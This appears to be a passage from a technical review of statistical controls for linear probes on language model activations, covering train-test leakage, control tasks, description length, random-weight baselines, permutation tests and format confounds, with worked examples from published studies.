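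Shared content can cause the same problem even when the categories are balanced. Suppose a dataset of true and false statements about cities has ten statements that mention India, five true and five false. If a random split puts all five true ones and three of the false ones in the training set, a probe can learn to associate "India" with truth, but the two statements left for testing are both false. Because the India statements are evenly split overall, any imbalance between true and false in the training set leaves the opposite imbalance in the test set.

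The effect is strongest when every city appears in exactly one true and one false statement. If a random 80% of the statements go into the training set, about 80% of the test statements will have their partner there. A probe that only memorizes each city's training label would get all of these test statements wrong and half of the rest right, for about 10% accuracy. Collecting more cities wouldn't help, because each new city would add another pair.

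Results from Gao and colleagues fit this explanation. One of their datasets, CounterFact, contains true and false statements about many subjects. They first split it at random, then repeated the analysis with all statements about a subject on the same side of the split. Grouping normally lowers accuracy, but here average accuracy over all layers and models rose from about 75% to 79% for RAPTOR and from about 74% to 79% for xRFM. One would expect this increase if the random split had often put a true statement in the training set and its false counterpart in the test set.

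Grouping also shrank RAPTOR's advantage over xRFM at the best layer from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.61). RAPTOR may have looked better on this dataset only because the original split hurt it less.

A score far below chance usually means that the split has made the test set depend on the training set, so it doesn't justify reversing the probe's predictions and reporting a success. It also means that 50% can be the wrong baseline for judging a positive result, which is one reason to measure the chance level directly with a permutation test.

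### How many examples are enough?

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to calculate how large a probing dataset should be. Common datasets at the time ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and researchers had no quantitative method for choosing a size. The paper considers comparisons between two set-ups, such as the same probe on two different models. The researcher first runs a small pilot study to measure the accuracy of each set-up. If the two accuracies are almost equal, there may be no real difference for more data to reveal. Otherwise, the researcher looks for a training set large enough that each probe's accuracy is within half the observed gap of its best possible accuracy, so that the order of the two set-ups should hold.

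To find this size, they use a standard bound from learning theory. Except with a small probability δ, the trained probe's accuracy differs from the best possible accuracy by at most

√(2 ln(2F/δ) / n)

where n is the number of training examples and F is the number of different probes that training could produce. With 4,096 dimensions and δ = 10⁻⁸, Zhu and colleagues calculate that a bound of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples. This would be the recommended training set for a pilot study with a gap of ten percentage points.

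Zhu and colleagues miscalculate F. They assume that each weight can take 2³² values and set F to 2³² × 4,097, but 4,097 weights, including the constant, have (2³²)^4,097 possible combinations. With the correct value, the same bound requires about 73 million examples. Even their smaller figure would rule out most probing studies, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible data. The two-category example needs only 50 examples per category for 96% accuracy, and Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes could detect spam after training on a handful of positive examples.

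The method still worked as a rule of thumb. Zhu and colleagues tested it on tasks such as recognising the tense of a sentence, using activations from BERT and other models of the time. In all the comparisons they studied, the recommended sizes gave a power above 0.8, the usual target. This is probably because the recommended size quadruples when the gap halves, as in ordinary power calculations.

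An ordinary power calculation gives more practical numbers for the simpler question of whether a probe beats chance. A researcher needs about 47 independent test examples if the probe's true accuracy is 70%, and about 194 if it is 60%, assuming two equally common categories, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. These figures are for testing a probe that is already trained, and its accuracy depends partly on the size of the training set.

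## Which controls show that a result is not an artefact of the probe or the sample?

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even on a large test set, a probe can achieve a high score mostly by memorising. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words nearly always have the same tag, and most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe could therefore score well by identifying each word and memorising its tag, even if the model's representations encoded nothing about grammar.

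Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this ability. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" gets tag 17, then 17 is the right answer wherever "dog" appears, in training and in testing. The random tags follow no rule, so a probe has to learn them word by word, and it can only guess when a word is missing from the training set. Comparing this control task with the real one gives

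selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, using almost 40,000 sentences and 45 tags. Besides linear probes, they tested small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
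| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network beat the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Reducing the network's hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags and made it much more selective. But using a linear probe doesn't prevent memorisation, since even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right.

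Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on memorizing words.

Selectivity values from different studies are hard to compare. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), Starace, Papakostas and colleagues report 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on random ones for a neural-network probe on RoBERTa, a selectivity of 33 points. They used only 17 tags and a different set of sentences. They also stopped training on the random tags after as many steps as the real task had needed. If memorising takes longer than learning a rule, stopping then raises selectivity by itself.

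### Random labels for whole prompts

Studies of concept categories usually label whole prompts, not words. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences. Prompts are difficult because, unlike words, they usually don't recur.

If a researcher tosses a coin to label each of 64 prompts, the test labels are independent of everything in the training set, so any classifier has an expected test accuracy of 50%, however much it can memorise. This "control accuracy" would be the same for a neural network with millions of weights and a probe with ten, so subtracting it from the real accuracy does not measure memorisation.

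The random-label control in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) may not rule out computation by the probe itself. The paper uses attention probes, which combine information from many tokens, to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. These probes reached 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe. An attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, which the paper interprets as evidence that the probes read out information and don't perform extra computation. But if each question had its own random label, any probe would be expected to score at chance, whatever it computed.

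Random labels for individual prompts are still useful for finding leakage, which occurs when information about the test labels gets into training. Suppose a researcher has 64 texts and 2,048 coordinates, and picks the ten coordinates that correlate best with the labels across all 64 texts before running cross-validation. If the labels were random and the coordinates independent, those ten would have correlations of about 0.4 with the labels, and a probe using them would reach a cross-validated accuracy of roughly 90%. Such high accuracy on random labels reveals the leakage, which the researcher can remove by choosing the coordinates again within each training fold.

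Random labels can test for memorisation only if they are assigned to something that recurs in both the training and test sets, such as a topic or template. If 64 prompts come from eight templates, the researcher can assign each template a random label and apply it to all eight of its prompts. A probe that recognises templates will then do well on this control task. If the probe scores 95% on the real categories and 94% on the random ones, the 95% is not evidence that the model encodes the category.

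Usama and Chang's probe may only have learned to recognise the 19 system prompts. They could use this control to test that, by assigning the prompts to five random groups and checking whether accuracy stays near 97.8%.

### Objections to control tasks

A probe can memorise words only if the activations make words easy to tell apart, so control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) demonstrated this with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains a sequence of artificial tokens to make the model itself output the tag. They repeated the tests on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

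| Method | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Real tags, random model | Random tags, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Neural-network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

On the random model, prompting barely beats the 12.6% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least without help from the model. Yet it has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, about 20 points, which taken alone would suggest that it memorises most. A low selectivity can therefore mean that the activations preserve word identity well.

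Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control task itself. The best possible solution is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language. Pimentel and colleagues prefer to keep the real labels and simplify the activations. Their control function c replaces an activation R with something less informative, such as a vector that depends only on the word and not on its context. The gain is the information about the label T that this replacement loses:

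gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Here H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once R is known. They estimate each term from the test loss of the best probe they can train. For English parts of speech, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained with fastText vectors, which ignore context, and 0.23 bits with activations from multilingual BERT. The gain of 0.16 bits is 4.4% of the total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. BERT had a positive gain in only five of the 11 languages tested.

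For Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, although the true gain can't be negative if the activation identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute negative estimates to the difficulty of training the probes on finite data. With only a few dozen examples, the estimation error could easily be larger than the gain.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent as criteria for selecting probes. They prove that the two criteria have almost the same error if the random labels are independent of the activations. But this assumption doesn't fit the original control task, where each word's random tag is fixed and a good probe can predict it from the activation. Their experiments, which covered more than 10,000 probe settings, are also less conclusive than they suggest,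 because the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gave correlations of 0.06 to 0.18, but all of these values are low.

A researcher can adapt the idea of a control function to prompts by training the same kind of probe on a simple description of each text, such as its word counts. If this probe does as well as the one trained on activations, the result may depend only on which words the texts contain.

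Pimentel and colleagues also point out that if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentences do. Finding that information in the activations therefore can't show what the model has computed. It is more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract the information, which they leave to future work.

### Description length

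*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. With two equally common categories and no probe, each label takes one bit. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is less than one when p is above one half.

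In the simpler of their two versions, the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total length for K categories is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on blocks 1 to i assigns to the correct labels in the next one. A category that a probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code, because the savings begin early.

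The example of two categories in 6,400 dimensions shows how this works with 64 texts. Suppose each probe is trained on equal numbers of texts from the two categories and gives its predicted label a probability equal to its true accuracy.

| Labels sent | Labels available for training | Probe accuracy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | – | 8.0 bits |
| 9–16 | 8 | 71% | 6.9 bits |
| 17–32 | 16 | 78% | 12.1 bits |
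| 33–64 | 32 | 86% | 18.5 bits |

The total is about 46 bits, 18 fewer than without a probe. Such a saving is unlikely to arise by chance, because at most a fraction 2^−k of all possible labellings can have a code that saves k bits or more. If the labels had been assigned by coin toss, the probability of saving 18 bits or more would be at most 1 in 260,000, provided the researcher had fixed the order of the texts and the probe's settings in advance.

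Overconfidence also lengthens the code. When a probe assigns 99.9% probability to the wrong label, encoding the correct one takes about 10 bits. A probe that is this confident in every prediction but only 71% accurate needs almost three bits per label, far more than using no probe. Logistic regression without a penalty easily becomes this confident on a small dataset, so the code can fail to compress the labels even when the category is real.

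Voita and Titov applied their method to the tagging data from Hewitt and Liang, with a neural-network probe.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

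At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones. This layer gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so a probe can easily memorise one tag per word but can't tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The code for the random tags is still much longer, because the probe needs many more examples to learn them. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave them a longer code.

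### Models with random weights

Part of what a probe finds may already be present in the input. To measure this part, a researcher can run the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, which has the same number of dimensions as the trained model but has learned nothing from text.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests this baseline on the sentiment of film reviews. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper trains linear probes on 1,000 sentences, using averaged activations from trained BERT and from 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random copies.

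A linear probe can detect sentiment even in a random network, because the network gives a word such as "wonderful" the same initial vector every time. The average over a sentence therefore still reflects which words it contains, and the probe can learn that some of these words are positive and others negative. BERT may still represent sentiment, but this test can't distinguish such a representation from a record of the words.

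The strength of the baseline depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and left the layers above them untrained. A linear probe still reached 96.3% on parts of speech, almost as much as on the trained model. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and logistic regression fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The two studies also used different models and training procedures, but trained word vectors already contain a lot of information about grammar. Keeping them therefore tests only what the later layers add, and researchers have to randomise them too if they want to test what the whole model has learned.

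A third experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates these contributions. It predicts the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The predictions explain about 45% of the variance when they use the model's initial vectors, and about 38% after those vectors pass through layers with random weights. The trained layers do slightly better than the initial vectors and, towards the end of the network, significantly better than the random layers. Most of the geographical information was therefore available before the first layer.

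Results from newer models also need an untrained baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for small groups of coordinates that respond to particular features and scores them on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Mistral 7B scored 0.84 with trained weights and 0.68 with random ones. Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B scored about 0.6 with random weights. A score of 0.65 would therefore be above chance but unremarkable for an untrained network.

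### A permutation test on 100 prompts

A control model with random weights tests where the information comes from. A permutation test checks whether the activations are reliably related to the labels at all. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole analysis, and repeats this many times to see what scores arise by chance.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used such a test with 100 prompts and activations of 8,192 dimensions. The prompts asked for help with ordinary situations, such as comforting a friend whose father had died. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct asked for clarification on 42 of them and responded in other ways to the rest. Jalal-Kamali wanted to know whether a linear probe could predict this choice from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

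The analysis covers every fourth layer, 20 in total, and uses nested cross-validation, which works as follows:

1. Divide the 100 prompts into five folds of 20, each with about the same proportion of the two responses.
2. Set one fold aside for testing. Split the other 80 prompts again into training and validation sets, and choose the strength of the penalty on large weights by validation performance.
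3. Train the probe on all 80 prompts with this penalty and score it on the 20 test prompts.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds as the test set and combine the results.

The inner split keeps the test prompts from influencing the penalty.

Jalal-Kamali reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two categories, so chance is 0.5 even though one response is more common. The probe reached 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. To test these scores, Jalal-Kamali repeated the procedure, including the choice of penalty, with 200 shuffles of the labels at each layer. Reusing the penalty chosen for the real labels would have given those labels an unfair advantage.

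The p-value for B shuffles is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. If the labels have no relation to the activations, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005. Jalal-Kamali found this value at every layer from 16 onwards, where the probe scored higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles. These equal p-values don't mean that the evidence was equally strong at all those layers, because 200 shuffles can't give a lower value. Reaching 0.001 would take at least 999 shuffles.

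A permutation test can't show whether the probe has detected the model's coming decision or just a property of the prompts. Some prompts were more ambiguous than others, and any competent model might encode that. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had not produced the responses. That probe reached 0.72, about 14 percentage points below the large model's best layer. By a rough calculation, the standard error of this gap is 6 points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that the gap may also arise because the larger model encodes the same prompts in more detail.

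Jalal-Kamali then changed the activations using a difference-of-means direction computed from half of the prompts. On the other 50 prompts, the model normally asked for clarification 40% of the time. Adding a large multiple of the direction raised this to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. In a separate test, removing the direction at all layers reduced the number of requests for clarification from 21 to 9 out of 50, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 19. The direction therefore affects the behaviour, which the probe's accuracy and p-value could not establish.

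### Correcting for many layers

Jalal-Kamali tests each of 20 layers separately and describes no correction for multiple tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The lowest possible p-value, 1/201, would then become 20/201, or about 0.10, so no layer could pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Passing would require at least 399 shuffles.

A better method is to apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record only the highest score. If one shuffled set of labels gives balanced accuracies of 0.55, 0.61 and 0.58 at three layers, the researcher records 0.61. After 200 shuffles, the researcher compares the best real score with the 200 recorded maxima, using the same formula for p. The lowest possible p-value is again 1/201, but the p-value now takes the choice of layer into account. Comparing each layer's real score with the same maxima also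 gives a corrected p-value for that layer.

Bonferroni's correction is equally strict whether 20 layers are nearly identical or unrelated. Taking the maximum score across layers for each shuffle accounts for how similar the layers are. If all layers contained the same activations, they would produce the same score for each shuffle, and taking the maximum would change nothing. If the layers were unrelated, the maxima would be much higher than the scores of a single layer. Every layer must use the same shuffled labels, because separate shuffles would lose the similarity between layers. A researcher who also tries several token positions or pooling methods should include them when taking the maximum.

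Correction would probably not change the main conclusion here. With 42 and 58 independent predictions, balanced accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 if the probe were guessing at random, so 0.866 is about seven standard deviations above 0.5. The weaker results at the earliest layers might not remain significant after correction.

### Grouped splits and grouped shuffles

Cross-validation and permutation tests can both fail when prompts are related. Suppose 64 prompts are divided evenly among eight templates, four for each category. A random split puts prompts from every template in both the training and test sets. A probe that recognises templates could then score nearly 100% even if the model did not encode the category.

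Shuffling the labels of the eight templates, so that all the prompts from a template still share a label, reveals that the probe is only recognising templates. It scores nearly 100% on these shuffled labels too. Each such shuffle is a control task in the sense of Hewitt and Liang, and the real score minus the average shuffled score measures selectivity. Shuffling the 64 labels individually hides the problem, because prompts from the same template get different labels and recognising the template no longer helps. The shuffled scores fall to about 50%, far below the score on the real labels, and the researcher gets a p-value of 1/201 for an effect that comes entirely from the templates.

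A grouped split keeps all the prompts from one template on the same side of the train-test divide, so the probe is tested on templates it has never seen. Paraphrases, translations and questions about the same passage also belong in one group. The labels still need to be shuffled by template, because the eight prompts from a template tend to be right or wrong together.

The real sample size is the number of templates. There are only 70 ways to give four of eight templates one label and four the other. Swapping the two labels everywhere leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Writing a hundred more prompts for each template wouldn't lower it. With 12 templates split evenly, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/924, or about 0.002.

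Another design uses every template in both categories, for example by writing a deductive and an inductive version of each argument. Both versions should then stay on the same side of the train/test split, because separating them can push accuracy far below chance. To shuffle the labels, the researcher randomly decides for each pair whether to swap its two labels.

### The same test for cosine similarity

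A cosine analysis fits no weights, but it can also produce false positives. With 100 texts, 50 in each of two categories, there are 4,950 pairs. An ordinary significance test would treat the similarities of these pairs as independent measurements, but each text belongs to 99 pairs, so one unusual text affects 99 similarities.

The error can be large. Suppose a researcher asks whether deductive arguments are more similar to one another than to inductive arguments. Suppose also that the category makes no difference, but some texts are more similar to everything than others, perhaps because their activations lie closer to the overall average:

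cos(i, j) = m + aᵢ + aⱼ

Here m is a constant and the a values are independent, with standard deviation σ. The average similarity among deductive arguments minus the average between the two categories is then the average a of the deductive arguments minus that of the inductive ones. With 50 texts of each type, this difference has a standard deviation of

σ √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2σ

A test that treats pairs as independent uses 1,225 pairs of deductive arguments and 2,500 mixed pairs. Each similarity has a variance of 2σ², so the test assumes a standard deviation of

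√(2σ²/1,225 + 2σ²/2,500) ≈ 0.05σ

This is about a quarter of the true value. The test would give a significant difference at the 5% level about 63% of the time, even though the categories don't differ. Shuffling the labels "within" and "between" among the pairs has the same fault, because it also treats each pair as a separate measurement.

The solution is to compute the table of cosine similarities once, then repeatedly shuffle the category labels of the 100 texts and sort the pairs again into those within a category and those between categories. Changing a text's label affects all 99 of its pairs together, so the shuffled differences have the right spread. The p-value formula is the same as for a probe, and the procedure takes little compute because the similarities never change.

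The other precautions for probes also apply to cosine similarity. If the texts come from templates, the researcher should shuffle labels by template and leave out pairs from the same template, which corresponds to a grouped split. If the analysis covers several layers, the researcher should apply each shuffle to all of them and record the largest difference. A model with random weights is also a useful baseline, because texts that share many words often have similar activations even without training.

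The table below lists the error that each control can detect. None of the controls removes a difference in format or source that is consistent across the dataset.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | Tuning the probe on the test examples |
| Random label for each prompt | Leakage of test labels into training |
| Random label for each word, topic or template | Memorising words, topics or templates |
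| Grouped split | Recognising a template or paraphrase from the training set |
| Permutation test | Mistaking a chance score for a real effect |
| Maximum over layers | Reporting a lucky layer |
| Control function | Crediting context for what the words alone reveal |
| Description length | Treating a hard-to-learn category like an easy one |
| Model with random weights | Crediting training for information in the input |
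| Shuffling texts, not pairs | Treating overlapping pairs as independent evidence |

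## What can a probe that passes these controls still get wrong?

A probe can be accurate on unseen inputs, outperform every probe trained on shuffled labels, and still lead a researcher to a false conclusion. It may rely on a confound, a property such as format or source that varies with the category label. Or the activations may encode the category itself without the model using it.

### Three reasoning types from three benchmarks

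Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a common way of studying whether a model represents types of reasoning separately. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled each question with the type of reasoning its benchmark is meant to test.

| Type | Benchmark | Task | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Draw a logical conclusion from a passage | 4 |
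| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Answer a science question | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choose the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 |

The model was Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and 5,120 dimensions. For each of the 750 questions, Sahoo and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They trained a logistic regression at every layer to predict the reasoning type. The layer 32 regression reached 100% cross-validated accuracy, and a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002.

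A geometric analysis of the activations also separated the reasoning types. UMAP, an algorithm that compresses data to two dimensions without using labels, produced three separate clusters. By a nearest-neighbour measure, less than 1.5% of the activations fell inside the region of another reasoning type. The agreement between the probe and the geometric analysis is weak evidence that the model encodes reasoning type, because a difference between the benchmarks affects both methods.

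A probe trained to predict the benchmark also reached 100%. It could hardly do otherwise, because "deductive" and "from LogiQA" label exactly the same questions. The number of answer options can't be the only difference that the probe uses, since accuracy stayed nearly perfect when Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two benchmarks with four options. (They report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. This is probably a mistake, because identifying every αNLI question and guessing on the others would give 66.7%.)

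For their main test, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict each activation from the question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the residual. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

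### What subtracting the source removes

This conclusion goes too far, because the procedure leads to chance accuracy whatever caused the original difference. A regression that includes the source as a predictor can match each benchmark's average activation, so subtracting its predictions leaves residuals that average zero for every benchmark, apart from a small remainder due to the ridge penalty. Since each reasoning type comes from a single benchmark, the three types now have equal averages. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

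In the earlier example, activations are 100u + e in one category and 100u − e in the other, plus noise. Suppose each category comes from its own source. Regressing out the source then subtracts each category's mean, so only noise remains and accuracy falls to 50%. This happens whether e encodes the layout of the question or the type of reasoning.

Controlling for response length can also remove part of the difference that the researcher wants to find. The model writes its response after the recorded activation, so the length may be a consequence of how it reasons. For example, deduction may take more steps than induction and so produce longer responses.

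Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest a milder version that leaves out the source. But LogiQA and ARC have the same number of options, so the milder version would largely preserve any other difference between them, and a probe could probably still tell them apart. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the probe was using reasoning or vocabulary.

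A probe meant to detect the type of reasoning a question requires may instead detect which benchmark the question came from. Some ARC questions may not require induction, so a probe that detected reasoning type should disagree with the benchmark labels on a few of them. Perfect accuracy therefore suggests that the probe detects the benchmark. People could check this by labelling a sample of the questions by hand. Even if the probe does detect the benchmark, the model may still represent reasoning type separately.

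Sahoo and colleagues also looked for differences in the model's written reasoning. They compared the last-layer activations of each response with those of short descriptions of the three types, and assigned the response to the type with the highest cosine similarity. The assigned type matched the benchmark's label in 42.5% of cases, and they infer from this that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But if the figure covers all 750 responses, it is about five standard errors above chance. Raw cosine similarity can also easily miss a real difference, so the low agreement is weak evidence that no difference exists.

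The experiment therefore does not establish whether Qwen3-14B represents types of reasoning. It shows that 100% accuracy is no evidence for such a representation when each type comes from its own benchmark, because a probe that detected only format could reach the same accuracy.

### Crossing format and category

A small model of the activations shows what kind of dataset could separate the two explanations. Let t be +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and let f be +1 or −1 for two formats. Suppose that

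activation = tT + fF + noise

where T and F are fixed vectors. If both categories and both formats are equally common and r is the correlation between t and f, the difference between the category averages is

2(T + rF)

In Sahoo and colleagues' data, category and source coincide, so r = 1 and the difference is 2(T + F). No analysis of these activations alone can separate T from F. If each category appears equally often in each format, r is zero and F drops out.

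Regressing out the format works when the overlap is only partial. It removes F completely and leaves a difference of 2(1 − r²)T, which is zero when r = 1. With r = 0.9, 19% of the category difference remains, but it depends on the few examples with the unusual combination of category and format, about three in a dataset of 64 texts.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests, but the two also differ in format. Devbunova assembled four sets of prompts and trained two probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained on the first and third sets in the table, which had similar lengths, and the other was trained on all four. The last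 two columns show how many prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests from ShareGPT | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
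| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

In every row, the standard probe's output tracks the prompt's format. Rewriting the user requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe seems to respond to the rigid template of a benchmark question rather than to formal language.

The second probe may have done well only because it learned which of the four sets belong together. Each set has its own source or, for the rewritten requests, its own writing process, and the test prompts came from the same four sets. Usama and Chang's probe may similarly have learned to recognise individual system prompts.

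Another of Devbunova's results supports this suspicion. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, although researchers use both benchmarks to test whether models refuse harmful requests. The model may not recognise these prompts as tests, and if so, we shouldn't expect a probe to either. But the result provides no evidence that the second probe learned anything that generalises beyond its training sources.

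### Matched pairs

A dataset can rule out differences in source by drawing both categories from the same material. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs each question about cause and effect with its reverse. A pair might be "Does smoking cause cancer?" and "Does cancer cause smoking?" The two questions have the same length, format and words, so a probe can distinguish them only by word order or meaning. The study keeps both questions in a pair in the same cross-validation fold.

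Reasoning types allow a similar design. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) contains 216 abductive problems and 216 corresponding deductive ones, all in the form of short syllogisms. A pair in this style might be:

- Deduction: All infected plants are yellow. These plants are infected. So these plants are yellow.
- Abduction: All infected plants are yellow. These plants are yellow. So these plants are infected.

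The two arguments differ only in the order of their last two statements, but the deduction ends with something a person can see and the abduction ends with a hidden cause. If every pair followed this pattern, a probe on the last token could use that difference instead of the type of reasoning. Adding pairs that start from "All yellow plants are infected" would fix this, because their deductions would end with the hidden cause.

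A probe trained on matched pairs may also detect a broader category than intended, depending on what the pairs compare. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of six moral themes, including care/harm and fairness/cheating, to distinguish moral sentences about that theme from matched neutral sentences. The matching removes many differences in topic, but a care/harm probe could still succeed by detecting moral content of any kind. To show that it detects care and harm in particular, a researcher would also have to test it on sentences about fairness or loyalty.

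For categories that don't allow exact pairs, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) generates all the examples for a concept with the same language model and prompt. This avoids differences between sources, but according to the paper, subtle patterns may still reveal the label.

### Baselines that use only the words

Training a bag-of-words classifier takes little compute and helps show how much of a probe's result could come from surface cues. The classifier represents each text by its word counts and ignores word order. A common version, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. The researcher trains a logistic regression on these counts, using the same labels and split as for the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this kind of classifier and always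 guessing the most common category.

Simple word counts may miss some cues. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, therefore tries four text-only inputs: single words, words plus pairs of neighbouring words, sequences of three to five characters, and text length alone. It uses the best one as the baseline.

Another baseline is a probe on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. If E_v is the embedding of vocabulary item v, and v occurs c_v times in a text of N tokens, the probe's score for the averaged embeddings is

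w·(average embedding) + b = Σ (c_v/N)(w·E_v) + b

Every vocabulary item thus has a fixed weight, w·E_v, as in a bag-of-words classifier, but words with similar embeddings get similar weights. If "furious" appears in the training texts, the probe can also use "livid" in a new text. A bag-of-words classifier learns nothing about words it hasn't seen, so with only a few dozen training examples, the probe might beat it for this reason alone.

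For the baseline, the researcher has to average the embeddings over all tokens, even if the main probe uses only the last token. The last token's embedding reflects a single word or punctuation mark, so a baseline that used it alone would be far too easy to beat.

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compared TF-IDF with probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions. TF-IDF reached 54.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for chance. Probe accuracy rose from the input embeddings through the early layers and peaked at 63.6% at layer 11. With 800 test examples, the probe's lead of nine percentage points over TF-IDF is probably real, but word counts alone provide more than four fifths of the probe's advantage over chance.

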